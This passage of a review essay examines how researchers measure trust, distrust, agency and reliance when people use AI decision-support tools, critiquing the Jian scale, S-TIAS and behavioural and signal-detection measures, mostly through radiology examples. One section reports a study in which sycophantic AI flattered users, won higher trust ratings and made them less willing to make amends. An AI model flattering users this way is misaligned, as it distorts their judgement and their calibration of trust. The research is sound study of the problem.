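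Wang and Pushkarna also paired the individual ratings, which is more informative. Across 148 pairs, agency and control correlated at .83, while every other combination of two measures correlated between .60 and .69. Agency and control are closer to each other than to ownership or authorship. But the 148 pairs come from the same eight people, so they are much weaker evidence than pairs from 148 separate respondents would be.

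The questionnaire's design made a high correlation between agency and control likely. Its introduction defined sense of agency as "the feeling of being in control of one's own actions, and their outcomes". Participants then rated agency and control in grids with the same format, separated only by the ownership grid. When asked to define agency themselves, six of the eight also mentioned control over the process, but they had already read the questionnaire's definition. The result shows that people give similar answers when a survey defines one term using the other, but it leaves open whether better items could separate the two.

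In *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions* (2025), participants felt less agency and less control when an AI wrote replies from their answers to its questions than when they wrote without AI. The test statistics imply that there were 12 participants. Agency and control could still be different concepts, because one change to a system can easily affect both. In Xie and Qi's study, agency scores rose while control scores hardly changed, which could mean that the concepts differ or only that one set of items included understanding.

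The evidence that agency and perceived control differ is stronger for beliefs about life in general, where scores on the Sense of Agency Scale and Rotter's scale correlate only modestly. For experience with a particular AI system, the distinction rests mainly on theory. Researchers should not assume that two scores measure different things just because they have different names.

An experiment could largely settle whether agency and perceived control need separate scores. A hospital could give half of its radiologists a button that withdraws the software's marks from a patient's record, and tell them about it. Separately, it could ask half of all the radiologists to write down their own conclusion before seeing the software's. The button should mainly raise agreement with the perceived control item "I could correct the record if the software were wrong", while writing first should mainly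 raise agreement with the agency item "The diagnosis was my own decision". If each change affected only its own items, and a two-factor model fitted the answers better than a one-factor model, the hospital would have good reason to report two scores. If both sets of items always moved together, one score would be enough.

The table below compares the main instruments. Most of the evidence closest to high-stakes decisions comes from surveys, descriptions of systems and simulated work.

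| Instrument | Construct | Role of the respondent | Evidence in high-stakes settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotter's locus of control scale | Belief that one's own actions determine outcomes in life | Anyone | Indirect; does not ask about a system |
| Self-determination autonomy items | Experience of acting by choice | Anyone | Indirect in the general version |
| Perceived behavioural control items | Belief that one can carry out a specific action | Operator or overseer | Depends on the items written for each use |
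| Sense of Agency Scale | General belief that one is the agent of one's actions | Anyone | Links with psychiatric symptoms; no direct evidence about AI decisions |
| Chen and colleagues' two scales | Perceived loss of autonomy and of personal control | User of autonomous technology | Surveys on automated driving |
| Voyer and colleagues' scale | Perceived sharing of agency with AI | Customer | Consumer services only |
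| Jayasankar and Navamani's scale | An algorithm's control over work | Worker under algorithmic management | Factor analyses of workers' answers |
| Colquitt's procedural items | Voice, influence, appeal and other rules of fair process | Decision subject | Validated at a university and a manufacturer, not on AI decisions |
| Wang and colleagues' choice task | Value placed on human involvement and recourse | Job applicant | 1,919 job seekers choosing between described hiring systems |
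| Zhang and colleagues' control items | Perceived control over personal information | User of an AI agent | 450 people in simulated group chats |
| Ma and colleagues' decision agency items | Perceived control over how work proceeds | Operator | 800 online participants in a simulated humanitarian negotiation exercise |

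## Whether trust and distrust are one dimension or two

The trust and distrust items in a scale may also measure one thing or two. A radiologist can agree with both "I am confident in the system" and "I am wary of the system". Researchers usually score the Jian scale by reversing the wariness rating and averaging it with the others, so the two answers partly cancel out. That makes sense if distrust is just low trust, but if it is a separate attitude, the average loses information that a hospital may need.

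### The two positions

Schoorman, Mayer and Davis, whose 1995 definition of trust remains influential, argued in 2007 that trust and distrust are a single dimension. Saunders, Dietz and Thornhill, in *Trust and distrust*, quote their claim that "a complete lack of trust and distrust are the same thing".

In *Trust and Power*, the sociologist Niklas Luhmann saw trust and distrust as two ways of coping with uncertainty. In Scharowski and colleagues' summary, people who trust disregard bad outcomes and go ahead, while people who distrust focus on them and take precautions. On this account, distrust is more than a lack of trust, but it doesn't follow that people trust and distrust at the same time.

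Lewicki, McAllister and Bies (1998), in *Trust and distrust*, took that further step. They define trust as confident positive expectations of someone's conduct and distrust as confident negative expectations, and they let each vary from low to high. Low trust then means a lack of hope and confidence, while high distrust means fear, scepticism and vigilance. Applied to radiologists and their scan-reading software, the four combinations might look like this:

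| | Low distrust | High distrust |
|---|---|---|
| Low trust | Has just joined the hospital and knows nothing about the software | Has seen it miss obvious tumours and ignores its marks |
| High trust | Relies on it and sees little reason to check | Relies on it for large tumours and checks it closely on small ones |

The contentious case is high trust combined with high distrust. Schoorman and colleagues accept that someone can trust a coworker to do excellent research and still not want that coworker to present it to executives, but they attribute this to trust being specific to a task. *Models of Interpersonal Trust Development* (Lewicki, Tomlinson and Gillespie, 2006) describes similar cases, such as Italian journalists who cultivate politicians as sources but verify what they hear before publishing it.

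Both sides accept that someone can trust a person at one task and distrust the same person at another. Schoorman and colleagues think that both trusting and distrusting someone in general is unlikely and cannot last, whereas Lewicki and colleagues think this is common. The Jian scale is poorly suited to settling the disagreement because its items are about "the system", so a respondent who reports both trust and distrust may be thinking of large tumours for one item and small ones for the next.

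### What the correlation of −.95 shows

Jian and colleagues argued that trust and distrust are one dimension because words' average ratings for trust and for distrust had a correlation of −.95. Separate groups of students gave the two sets of ratings. If, for example, "honesty" averaged 2.5 for trust and −2.4 for distrust, "sneaky" averaged −2.3 for trust and 2.5 for distrust, and "opinion" averaged near zero for both, those three words alone would give a correlation close to −1.

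The correlation shows that words close in meaning to "trust" are far from "distrust". It does not show whether a person can trust and distrust the same system, because no student rated a system and none rated both trust and distrust. The same method would probably make "love" and "hate" look like opposites, even though someone can feel both toward the same person.

Two features of the procedure also made a strong correlation more likely. Averaging removes most of the disagreement between individual raters. The researchers had already dropped words that some people linked positively to trust and others negatively, and those words would have weakened the correlation.

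Jian and colleagues would have needed to ask people to rate an actual system on both trust and distrust, and then correlate the two ratings across people, to show that researchers need not measure distrust separately.

### What happens when people rate systems

Spain, Bustamente and Bliss (2008), in *Towards an empirically developed scale for system trust*, collected ratings of trust and distrust from 60 students who did a monitoring task with an automated aid. A model with two related factors fitted their answers better than a model with one.

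In a much larger test, Scharowski and colleagues analysed answers from 1,485 people in the United States. Each person watched a video of a chatbot and a video of an automated vehicle, one of which behaved well and the other badly. The good chatbot answered simple questions correctly, while the bad one gave answers such as that the sky is brown. The good vehicle drove safely through a city, while the bad one approached a crossing without seeming to slow down for a pedestrian. After each video, participants completed the Jian scale with "the AI" in place of "the system".

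The researchers compared a one-factor model with a model that had one factor for the seven trust items and another for the five distrust items:

| Fit index | Cut-off | One factor | Two factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSEA | below .06 | .157 | .103 |
| SRMR | .08 or lower | .085 | .051 |
| CFI | .95 or higher | .887 | .952 |

The one-factor model fails on every fit index. The two-factor model fits clearly better, but it only just passes on CFI and misses the RMSEA cut-off by a wide margin. The data are good evidence against a single factor, but much weaker evidence that two factors describe the answers properly. Something besides the two factors probably links some of the items.

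Trust and distrust scores correlated at −.70. Measurement error explains only part of the gap between that and −1. Alpha was .94 for the trust items and .88 for the distrust items, so if trust and distrust were exact opposites, their scores would still have correlated at only about −.91 (minus the square root of .94 × .88).

The correlation of −.70 also depends on the choice of videos. When half the ratings are for a dangerous car or a very poor chatbot and the other half are for good systems, trust and distrust are bound to move in opposite directions. The published averages and standard deviations imply a correlation of only about −.46 among people who watched the same video. Hospital staff who all use the same software are similarly rating a single system, so their trust scores could predict distrust much less well than −.70 suggests.

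The average scores, on the other hand, look like mirror images:

| Video | Trust | Distrust |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, correct answers | 4.57 | 2.31 |
| Chatbot, wrong answers | 2.00 | 4.81 |
| Vehicle, safe driving | 4.10 | 2.90 |
| Vehicle, unsafe driving | 2.06 | 4.95 |

The chatbot's errors lowered trust by 2.57 points and raised distrust by 2.50. For the vehicle, trust fell by 2.04 and distrust rose by 2.05. The second score would have added almost nothing for a researcher who wanted to know only which system people thought was better. The argument for using two scores depends on differences between people who rate the same system.

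Scharowski and colleagues also measured participants' emotions, because Luhmann and Lewicki link distrust to stronger negative feelings. Positive emotion correlated .41 with trust and −.17 with distrust, while negative emotion correlated −.32 with trust and .46 with distrust. If distrust were exactly the reverse of trust, each emotion would correlate equally strongly with both, but in opposite directions. The researchers take the difference in strength as further support for treating trust and distrust as two constructs.

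*Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors* (Wright, Fiore and colleagues, 2024) also found the same two groups of items. It analysed 503 completed Jian questionnaires from six US Army studies in which people worked with an autonomous agent to find targets. In one of the studies, trust scores were related to the agent's perceived reliability in all four trials, while distrust scores were related to it in only one. Wright and colleagues read this as a sign that distrust is distinct from trust. However, with the study's 20 participants, a correlation below about .44 is not statistically significant, so distrust scores may have had a similar link to perceived reliability that the study was too small to detect.

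McGrath and colleagues also found two factors in their first study, although their work supports scoring the scale as a whole. The distrust item "I am wary of the system" loaded on both factors, at .40 on distrust and .48 on trust. In the Army data, it clearly grouped with the other distrust items.

### Whether wording creates the second factor

All five distrust items in the Jian scale are unfavourable statements about the system, and all seven trust items are favourable. Any habit that affects how people answer unfavourable statements will therefore look like a distrust factor. Some people misread these statements or overlook the change of direction. Others give high ratings to everything, which raises their trust and distrust scores together and weakens the negative correlation between them. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this explanation and note that wording has distorted the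 factor structure of questionnaires on usability and website appearance. They reply that there is a theoretical reason to separate trust from distrust, which those topics lack. That theory is a reason to look for two factors, but it can't show that the two factors found are trust and distrust.

The results for emotions don't rule out the wording explanation either. If some people give high ratings to everything, every positive correlation becomes stronger and every negative one weaker. The published figures fit this pattern. Positive emotion correlates more strongly with trust (.41) than with distrust (−.17), and negative emotion correlates more strongly with distrust (.46) than with trust (−.32). Real differences between the two attitudes could produce the same numbers.

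Studies with other questionnaires have the same weakness. Sun and colleagues found that people who trust outsiders more also trust AI more, but do not see it as less risky. Sun and colleagues suggest that people keep trust and distrust separate. However, their risk factor consists entirely of unfavourable statements.

To separate the two explanations, a researcher needs favourable and unfavourable statements about both attitudes:

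| | Favourable statement | Unfavourable statement |
|---|---|---|
| About trust | "I am confident in the system" | "I lack confidence in the system" |
| About distrust | "I have no suspicions about the system" | "I am suspicious of the system" |

If trust and distrust are separate attitudes, "I lack confidence" should correlate most strongly with "I am confident", and negatively. If they only appear separate because of item wording, it should correlate most strongly with "I am suspicious". The researcher would need several items of each kind and would have to randomize their order, because the Jian scale puts all its distrust items first. A model with separate factors for content and wording could then estimate the correlation between trust and distrust after accounting for wording. If that correlation were nearly −1, one dimension would be enough.

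Another test would follow the same people over time. For example, radiologists could rate their trust and distrust of new software before using it and again after a month in which it worked well. Lewicki and colleagues expect both trust and distrust to be low when people know nothing about the other party. Trust should then rise on either view, but distrust should stay low if the two are separate dimensions and fall if they are one. People who tend to give high or low ratings would presumably do so both times, so their habits would have little effect on the change.

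### Whether one person reports both

To find out whether trust and distrust coexist in the same person, researchers have to count the people who report both. Finding two genuine factors would not be enough, because two quantities can be separate and still rarely occur in some combinations. Height and weight are separate, for example, but very few people are both extremely short and extremely heavy.

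*Understanding the Practices, Perceptions, and (Dis)Trust of Generative AI among Instructors* (2025) reports a survey of university teachers in the United States. Trust and distrust items again formed two factors. The researchers then split the teachers at the median of each score and concluded that the two attitudes may coexist. But a median split almost always produces a group with "high" scores on both. Even if trust and distrust were exact opposites, measurement error alone could weaken their correlation from −1 to −.90, and with normally distributed scores about 7% of people would then be above both medians. Also, if most people have little distrust, a person can score above the median on distrust without having much.

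Saunders and colleagues tested coexistence more directly, though with employers instead of AI. They interviewed staff at two British local authorities that were being reorganised. Each person sorted 49 cards, which named feelings such as "trusting", "distrustful" and "hopeful", by how strongly they felt each one about the changes. The researchers excluded eight people who had more than one target in mind, since trusting a manager and distrusting the chief executive would not count as coexistence. That left 56:

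| Feelings about the same target | People |
|---|---|
| Strong trust, no distrust | 10 |
| Some trust, no distrust | 16 |
| Neither | 11 |
| Some distrust, no trust | 11 |
| Strong distrust, no trust | 7 |
| Both, to some extent | 1 |

Only one of the 56 people reported both trust and distrust, and that person felt neither strongly. This weakens the claim that ambivalence is common. Yet 11 people reported neither, and nearly two thirds of them still felt hopeful and confident, so a lack of trust is not always distrust. Some people may also have avoided choosing both cards because the words sound contradictory, which would have hidden some ambivalence.

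Nine of the ten people with strong trust also chose the word "vigilant", which Lewicki and colleagues list as a sign of distrust. A technician told the interviewers, "I do trust, but I hold a little back just to make sure." On this evidence, people rarely describe themselves as both trusting and distrustful, but they often combine trust with watchfulness. For someone who supervises an AI system, being both trusting and watchful may matter more than whether watchfulness counts as distrust.

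### How one score hides different answers

Suppose a radiologist answers 6 to every item on the Jian scale. The seven trust items add up to 42. Reversing a rating means subtracting it from 8, so the five distrust items count as 2 each and add 10. The total is 52, which gives a mean of 4.33 across the 12 items.

The second radiologist is new. She rates six of the trust items 3 and the seventh, about familiarity, 4, which adds up to 22. She rates each of the five distrust items 2, which becomes 6 after reversal and adds 30. Her total is also 52, and her score is also 4.33.

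A third radiologist answers 6 to every trust item and 2 to every distrust item. The S-TIAS column uses the items on confidence, reliability and trust.

| Radiologist | Single score | Trust score | Distrust score | S-TIAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.33 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Second | 4.33 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Third | 6.00 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 |

A respondent who reports strong trust and strong distrust can get the same single score as one who reports little of either. Scharowski and colleagues therefore advise researchers to report separate averages for trust and distrust. This is sensible even for researchers who believe in one dimension, because they can calculate the single score from the two averages and the number of items in each, but can't recover the two averages from the single score.

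Separate trust and distrust scores can't show whether a radiologist who scores high on both is ambivalent or just chose 6 for every item. Wright and colleagues deleted questionnaires with the same answer throughout. They also deleted any in which at least three of the first five answers matched at least four of the last seven, which they called contradictory. These rules remove careless respondents but also people who sincerely report high trust and high distrust, so the remaining data cannot show how common such people are. Response times and items with an obvious correct answer ("Choose 2 here") would be a better check because they don't depend on how people answer the trust and distrust items.

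### What a short form leaves out

All three S-TIAS items are worded favourably, so the scale avoids the wording problem. But it gives the first and third radiologists the same score, although only the first is wary of the software and suspicious of its output. If the correlation between trust and distrust scores is about −.46 when people rate the same system, trust scores account for only about a fifth of the variation in distrust scores. Some of the rest comes from measurement error and rating habits, but some may be real wariness that a short form built from trust items would miss.

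Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, argue that wariness protects people from overtrust. Lowering someone's trust in a system makes them less likely to follow it, whether it is wrong or right. People need to notice when they should not rely on it. Visser and colleagues connect this ability with "healthy distrust", and cite psychological experiments in which distrust improved memory and trusting participants accepted more misinformation. They concede that researchers have rarely tested the two-dimensional view.

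Blanket distrust would not solve the problem either, because a safety lead who suspects every output may switch off software that finds tumours the radiologists miss. It would be more useful to trust the software enough to let it run while still looking for failures, an attitude closer to the vigilance of the trusting employees in the British study.

A hospital that needs a short questionnaire for its safety leads could add "I am wary of the system" to the S-TIAS and report the answer separately. Averaging it with the other three items would again mix trust and distrust in one score. The hospital should still read the two results together, because a single item is a rough measure and the mixed loadings in the study by McGrath and colleagues suggest that some people treat wariness as a lack of confidence. A safety lead who scores 6 on trust and 5 on wariness probably thinks the software is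 good but needs watching, while one who scores 2 on trust and 5 on wariness probably thinks it is bad.

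## Whether reported trust tracks the system and predicts reliance

A hospital that wants to know whether its radiologists use scan-reading software well could skip the questionnaire and look at their decisions, because a patient's treatment depends on the diagnosis, whatever the radiologist thinks of the software. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) gives much the same reason for studying behaviour. On this view, what matters is whether people follow the software when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, and a hospital can count how often they do each.

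Most researchers ask people about trust rather than measuring reliance. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that 57 measured trust, 41 of them by self-report. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that counted good and bad reliance. They argue that a trust rating does not show whether someone relies on AI appropriately, since people can report high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them.

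### Counting good and bad reliance

The simplest behavioural measure is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which a person's final decision matches the AI's. It cannot separate a radiologist who followed the software from one who had already reached the same conclusion. In 20 of the 22 experiments, researchers therefore had people decide first, showed them the AI's advice and let them change their minds. This allows two more informative measures, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023:

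- Relative AI reliance covers cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance covers cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share in which the person kept the right answer.

In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, an online experiment with dermatologists, relative AI reliance was 10% (139 of 1,384 cases) and relative self-reliance was 86% (487 of 569). Ideally both would be 100%. The dermatologists reported less trust in the AI, and switched to its correct advice less often, than members of the public who had classified art by period in an earlier study. Lower reported trust went with lower reliance in this comparison, although the tasks were very different.

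The researchers suggest that expertise and higher stakes made the dermatologists more critical of the advice, and report that the dermatologists followed incorrect advice less often than correct advice. However, the dermatologists gave up a correct answer in 14% of cases when the AI was wrong, and adopted its answer in only 10% of cases when it was right and they were wrong. The second group of cases was probably harder, so the comparison doesn't prove that they couldn't tell good advice from bad. High self-reliance doesn't prove that they could, either, since someone who ignored the AI completely would score 100% on that measure.

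For numerical judgements, researchers often calculate the weight of advice:

weight = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If a radiologist measures a tumour at 20 mm, the software measures it at 30 mm and she settles on 23 mm, the weight is 3/10, or 0.3. According to Love and colleagues, 0.3 is the typical average in such studies. An average can mislead, because someone who adopts the advice in full 30% of the time and ignores it otherwise also averages 0.3. The weight measures only how much the advice influenced the decision, and whether that influence was good depends on whether the advice was right.

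These experiments provide limited evidence about hospitals or banks. Of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used laypeople or online workers as participants, and seven used a simulated AI. Asking participants to decide before they see the AI's answer also differs from practice in many workplaces, where the software shows its answer immediately. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) compared the two arrangements and found no evidence that deciding first reduces overreliance. Their result doesn't support using it as a safeguard, though it slightly eases the concern that it distorts measurements of reliance.

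### Why people rely on systems they don't trust

A hospital can't learn why radiologists follow its software just by counting how often they do. Stites, Matzen and colleagues (2026), in *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*, point out that two people can both rely on a system even though only one of them thinks it is trustworthy. If radiologists follow the software too often because they overestimate it, the hospital could show them the software's errors. But if they do so because they have only ninety seconds per scan, the hospital would do better to give them more time.

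Workload is the best-studied alternative to trust as an explanation for reliance. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, cites several studies in which people depended more on automation as their tasks got harder, and a few that found the opposite. In one experiment she describes, people with a heavier workload looked at the automated task less and reported less trust in the automation. A researcher who had only tracked their eyes might have concluded that they trusted it more.

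Habit can also drive behaviour. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* (Wong, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes alert fatigue among clinicians, who override many medication warnings because they are frequent and often irrelevant. A doctor who has seen many warnings during a shift may dismiss the next one without judging it.

Some people rely on a system they doubt because the alternatives are harder to use. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview study, students doubted AI's competence, citing invented facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, but still used it heavily. They trusted human experts more but consulted them less, partly because of social barriers to asking for help.

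People compare the system with themselves when deciding whether to rely on it. Patton ran three experiments in which participants could choose whether to use automation, for example to help them detect hostile ships. They used it more when their trust in it was high relative to their confidence in their own ability. In the third experiment, their use of it also depended on how demanding they found the task. A radiologist who rates her trust in the software 5 out of 7 and her confidence in herself 6 may therefore use it less than a trainee who rates his trust 4 and his confidence 2.

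### Matching the measure to the stage of trust

Kohn and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the two approaches by matching a kind of measure to each of the six components in Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's model of trust in organisations. Trust itself is only one of those components. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| Component | Example | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity to trust | The radiologist tends to trust new technology | Questionnaire before use |
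| Perceived trustworthiness | She thinks the software finds most tumours | Questionnaire before or during use |
| Trust | She is willing to depend on it for a difficult scan | Questionnaire or physiological measure during or after use |
| Perceived risk | She thinks a mistake on this scan could cost a life | No trust measure assigned |
| Risk-taking | She signs the report without a second look | Observed behaviour |
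| Outcome | A biopsy confirms or contradicts the report | No trust measure assigned |

On this model, questionnaires and behavioural measures complement each other because they capture different steps. Perceived risk also influences whether trust leads to action. Two radiologists with equal trust may act differently if only one thinks a mistake would be serious, so a study that measures trust and behaviour should also measure perceived risk.

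Physiological measures appeal to researchers because they can run continuously without interrupting anyone. Asking people about trust may also change what they do next, and Schrills, Franke and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to test this. So far, though, no physiological signal reliably measures trust.

Eye movements are the most promising behavioural measure of trust. Stites and colleagues describe a study of automated parking in which people spent more time watching a system they trusted less. Patton reports an average correlation of −.31 between trust and monitoring, and suggests that monitoring may be the best such measure. But that average comes from three correlations in two studies, one with 35 participants and one with six. It also leaves out a third study, in which people who trusted the automation more sought additional information more often (a correlation of .35). Patton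 excluded it because participants had to click for the information, which takes more effort than a glance.

Heart rate has been a worse measure of trust. In a study of a self-driving golf cart, it hardly matched questionnaire answers or behaviour, perhaps because it also reflects stress and workload.

Stites and colleagues recorded brain activity while people watched a simulated model make mistakes. One late brain response to the mistakes was larger when the model was right 90% of the time than when it was right 60% of the time, presumably because the mistakes were more surprising. In one of the conditions with the less reliable model, people who reported more trust had a smaller response. In an earlier experiment, a different brain response to errors was larger in people with more trust. These results are too inconsistent for a hospital to measure trust with brain recordings.

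### How well trust scores predict behaviour

Patton collected 25 correlations between people's trust ratings and their behaviour (either using the automation or agreeing with it) from ten papers on automation. The correlations ranged from −.23 to .71 and averaged .15, so trust explained about 2% of the differences in behaviour. The extremes come from very small studies, and the study behind the .71 had only six participants. The largest study, with 360 participants, found a correlation of .30 for a less automated version of the system and .09 for a more automated one. Weighting each correlation by its number of participants gives an average of about .16, so the small studies don't explain the low average.

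*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), the published version of the review, likewise concludes that people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more. This is a serious problem for researchers who infer trust from behaviour or behaviour from trust, but less of a problem for the theory that trust influences reliance, which allows for other influences.

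Measurement error lowers the correlation but can't account for most of the gap. If the questionnaires had a reliability of .90 and the behavioural measures .50, the correlation without measurement error would still be only .15 / √(.90 × .50), or about .22.

A mismatch in scope may matter more, since many researchers compare one rating of the whole system with dozens of separate decisions, some easy and some hard. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) notes that earlier studies found no link between reliance and people's general propensity to trust. Its researchers instead ask for a rating after each decision and test whether that rating predicts the next decision.

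Several recent experiments with AI have found closer links, including Kopka and colleagues' study of health advice. In a fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, reprinted in Sun's *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people saw an AI system's verdicts. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), participants approved or rejected an expert's decision before and after talking to an AI, and between 38% and 44% of them moved from approval to rejection. Of the kinds of trust measured, only trust in the AI's competence predicted reliance.

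| Work | Trust measure | Behaviour | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patton's review | Various ratings of automation | Using the automation or agreeing with it | Average correlation .15 |
| Kopka and colleagues | Trust in one piece of health advice | Switching to the advice | Correlation .35 |
| Kopka and colleagues | Jian scale | Switching to the advice | Correlation .24 |
| Warren and colleagues | Trust scale | Agreeing with the AI's advice | Correlation .43 |
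| *Personalized to Persuade* | Trust in the AI's competence | Approving or rejecting the expert's decision after talking to the AI | Standardised coefficient .21, allowing for the person's initial view |

The figures are not directly comparable, because the highest one uses agreement with the AI, which includes cases where people would have reached the same verdict alone. People whose own judgement often matches the AI's have good reason to trust it, so trust and agreement would correlate even if the AI never changed anyone's mind. Still, the links are all positive, and far weaker than the link McGrath and colleagues found between trust and stated intentions.

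How far people intend to rely on AI advice may also depend more on what they think of the specific advice than on their opinion of AI in general. In *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), a study of financial advice, general trust in AI predicted intended reliance with a coefficient of .23. The coefficient fell to .05 after controlling for people's judgements of the advice and their trust in it. A bank that surveys its loan officers about AI in general would therefore learn little about how they will treat its credit model's recommendations.

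*Trust and Calibration in AI-mediated Decision Support under Conditions of Risk*, a synthesis of earlier studies, concludes that falls in reported trust do not consistently lead to matching falls in reliance. It also found few studies that measured reliance after a system's performance got worse. So if a hospital's survey shows that trust fell after a software failure, the hospital can't assume that its radiologists have started checking more carefully.

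### Whether trust follows the quality of the system

A trust score could be useful even if it predicted individual behaviour badly, as long as it was higher for good systems than for bad ones. There is fairly good evidence that trust scores meet this condition when the difference between systems is large. McGrath and colleagues found this using written descriptions, and Patton and Wickens found it in experiments that varied the reliability of automation. As reliability rose, trust ratings increased about twice as fast as people's dependence on the automation.

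Gradual changes in one system are harder to detect with trust ratings. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, the automation became steadily more reliable for one group and less reliable for the other. The first group came to depend on it more and the second less, but trust ratings did not change in either group. The researchers suspect that answering before seeing the automation's advice may have changed how people perceived it. If the result holds elsewhere, a hospital that waits for trust scores to fall could miss a slow decline in its software's reliability, even after its radiologists have begun to depend on it less.

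Good performance does not always increase trust either. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people planned university courses with an adviser. In some versions, the adviser made a mistake and an AI assistant visibly helped to correct it. The mistake reduced trust in the adviser, but the correction did not raise trust in the AI, perhaps because participants already expected it to work. Similarly, a patient who learns that software caught a doctor's error may lose trust in the doctor without gaining any in the software.

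Trust scores can also rise for bad reasons. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with their users or flatter them too much. In one experiment, 804 people imagined being someone whom readers of an online forum had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute. They then read an AI response that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own over eight rounds with an AI that the researchers had instructed to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified.

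Participants rated the AI on the MDMT trust questionnaire, with items such as "is capable" for trust in its performance and "has integrity" for moral trust. The flattering version scored higher on both:

| Rating of the flattering AI compared with the critical one | Imagined dispute | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in its performance | 6% higher | 8% higher |
| Moral trust | 6% higher | 9% higher |
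| Quality of its responses | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Intention to use it again | 13% higher | 13% higher |

In the live conversations, the increases in trust were modest, a little under half a point on a scale from 0 to 7. People who had talked to the flattering AI were also more convinced that they had been right and less willing to apologise or make amends.

Whether this trust was less deserved depends on the experiment. In the imagined disputes, the flattering answer contradicted the judgement of the forum's readers. If the readers were right, people gave worse advice higher ratings, including for competence. In the real conflicts, nobody knew who was right, and the researchers had fixed both AIs' verdicts in advance, so neither AI deserved much trust as a judge. There was also no neutral version, so the difference in ratings may come partly from people marking down an AI that told them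 their behaviour was unacceptable.

The MDMT may have measured people's attitudes correctly here, since those who scored the flattering AI higher probably did trust it more. But their trust was poorly calibrated, which no trust score can reveal by itself. Other qualities can raise trust too. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, trust ratings correlated strongly with how usable people found the system. If a hospital made its diagnostic software easier to use, trust might rise without any improvement in the diagnoses.

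### How equal trust scores can hide different decisions

Suppose the software labels 100 scans "tumour" or "no tumour" and gets 80 right. Radiologists then accept or override each result. Because there are only two options, an override corrects a wrong result and makes a correct one wrong.

The first radiologist accepts all 100 results and gets 80 diagnoses right. The second overrides 15 of the 20 errors and 5 of the 80 correct results, so she gets 75 + 15 = 90 right. Both might average 5.5 out of 7 on the S-TIAS, even though he trusts the software because he has never noticed a mistake, and she trusts it because it is usually right and she catches most of its errors.

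Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell signals from noise, can describe the difference. Here the signal is an error by the software. The hit rate is the share of errors that the radiologist overrides, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct results they override. The table adds two more radiologists for comparison.

| Radiologist | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Correct diagnoses |
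|---|---|---|---|
| First: accepts everything | 0 of 20 (0%) | 0 of 80 (0%) | 80 |
| Second: overrides selectively | 15 of 20 (75%) | 5 of 80 (6.25%) | 90 |
| Third: overrides 20 results at random | 4 of 20 (20%) | 16 of 80 (20%) | 68 |
| Fourth: overrides more readily | 18 of 20 (90%) | 14 of 80 (17.5%) | 84 |

The second and third radiologists each agree with the software on 80 of 100 scans, but one is 10 points more accurate than the software and the other is 12 points less accurate. Their agreement rates don't show this difference, and a trust score might not either.

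The theory assumes that each result gives the radiologist some impression of being wrong. Errors give a stronger impression on average, but the two overlap. She overrides a result when the impression passes some threshold. Sensitivity is how far apart the average impressions for errors and correct results are, so it measures her ability to tell them apart. Response bias is where she puts the threshold. A common measure of sensitivity is

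d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. For the second radiologist, d′ is 0.67 − (−1.53), or about 2.2. For the third it is zero, because he overrides errors and correct results at the same rate. The fourth also has a d′ of about 2.2. He is as good at recognising errors as the second radiologist but needs less evidence before he overrides the software.

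His lower threshold catches three more errors but overrides nine more correct results. That is worthwhile only if missing an error does more than three times as much harm as overriding a correct result. The best bias therefore depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, while more sensitivity always helps. d′ can't be calculated for the first radiologist, who may be unable to spot errors or may spot some and defer to the software anyway.

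A trust score more plausibly reflects bias than sensitivity. Its items ask about the system as a whole, so a high rating suggests a general readiness to accept its output, right or wrong. *Adjust for Trust* similarly predicts that people with high trust will accept more incorrect advice and people with low trust will reject more correct advice. Trust could also affect sensitivity indirectly. If radiologists who trust the software look at scans less carefully, as small eye-tracking studies tentatively suggest, they may become worse at recognising errors. On the other hand, someone who is good at catching errors can more safely trust the software.

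In one experiment, labelling answers "ChatGPT" rather than "Computer" made people somewhat more likely to accept them, with no sign that it made people better at finding mistakes. In *The ChatGPT source cue shapes answer acceptance in a reasoning task*, Fabio, Rantuccio and Bruno (2026) showed 103 people 30 prepared answers to trick questions and simple sums, half labelled "ChatGPT" and half "Computer". People accepted 68.0% of the answers labelled ChatGPT and 63.4% of the others, and the difference was clearest on the simple sums. On the trick questions, the label had no detectable effect on sensitivity, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (*p* = .93), and its effect on bias, the general tendency to accept answers, was not statistically significant (*p* = .08).

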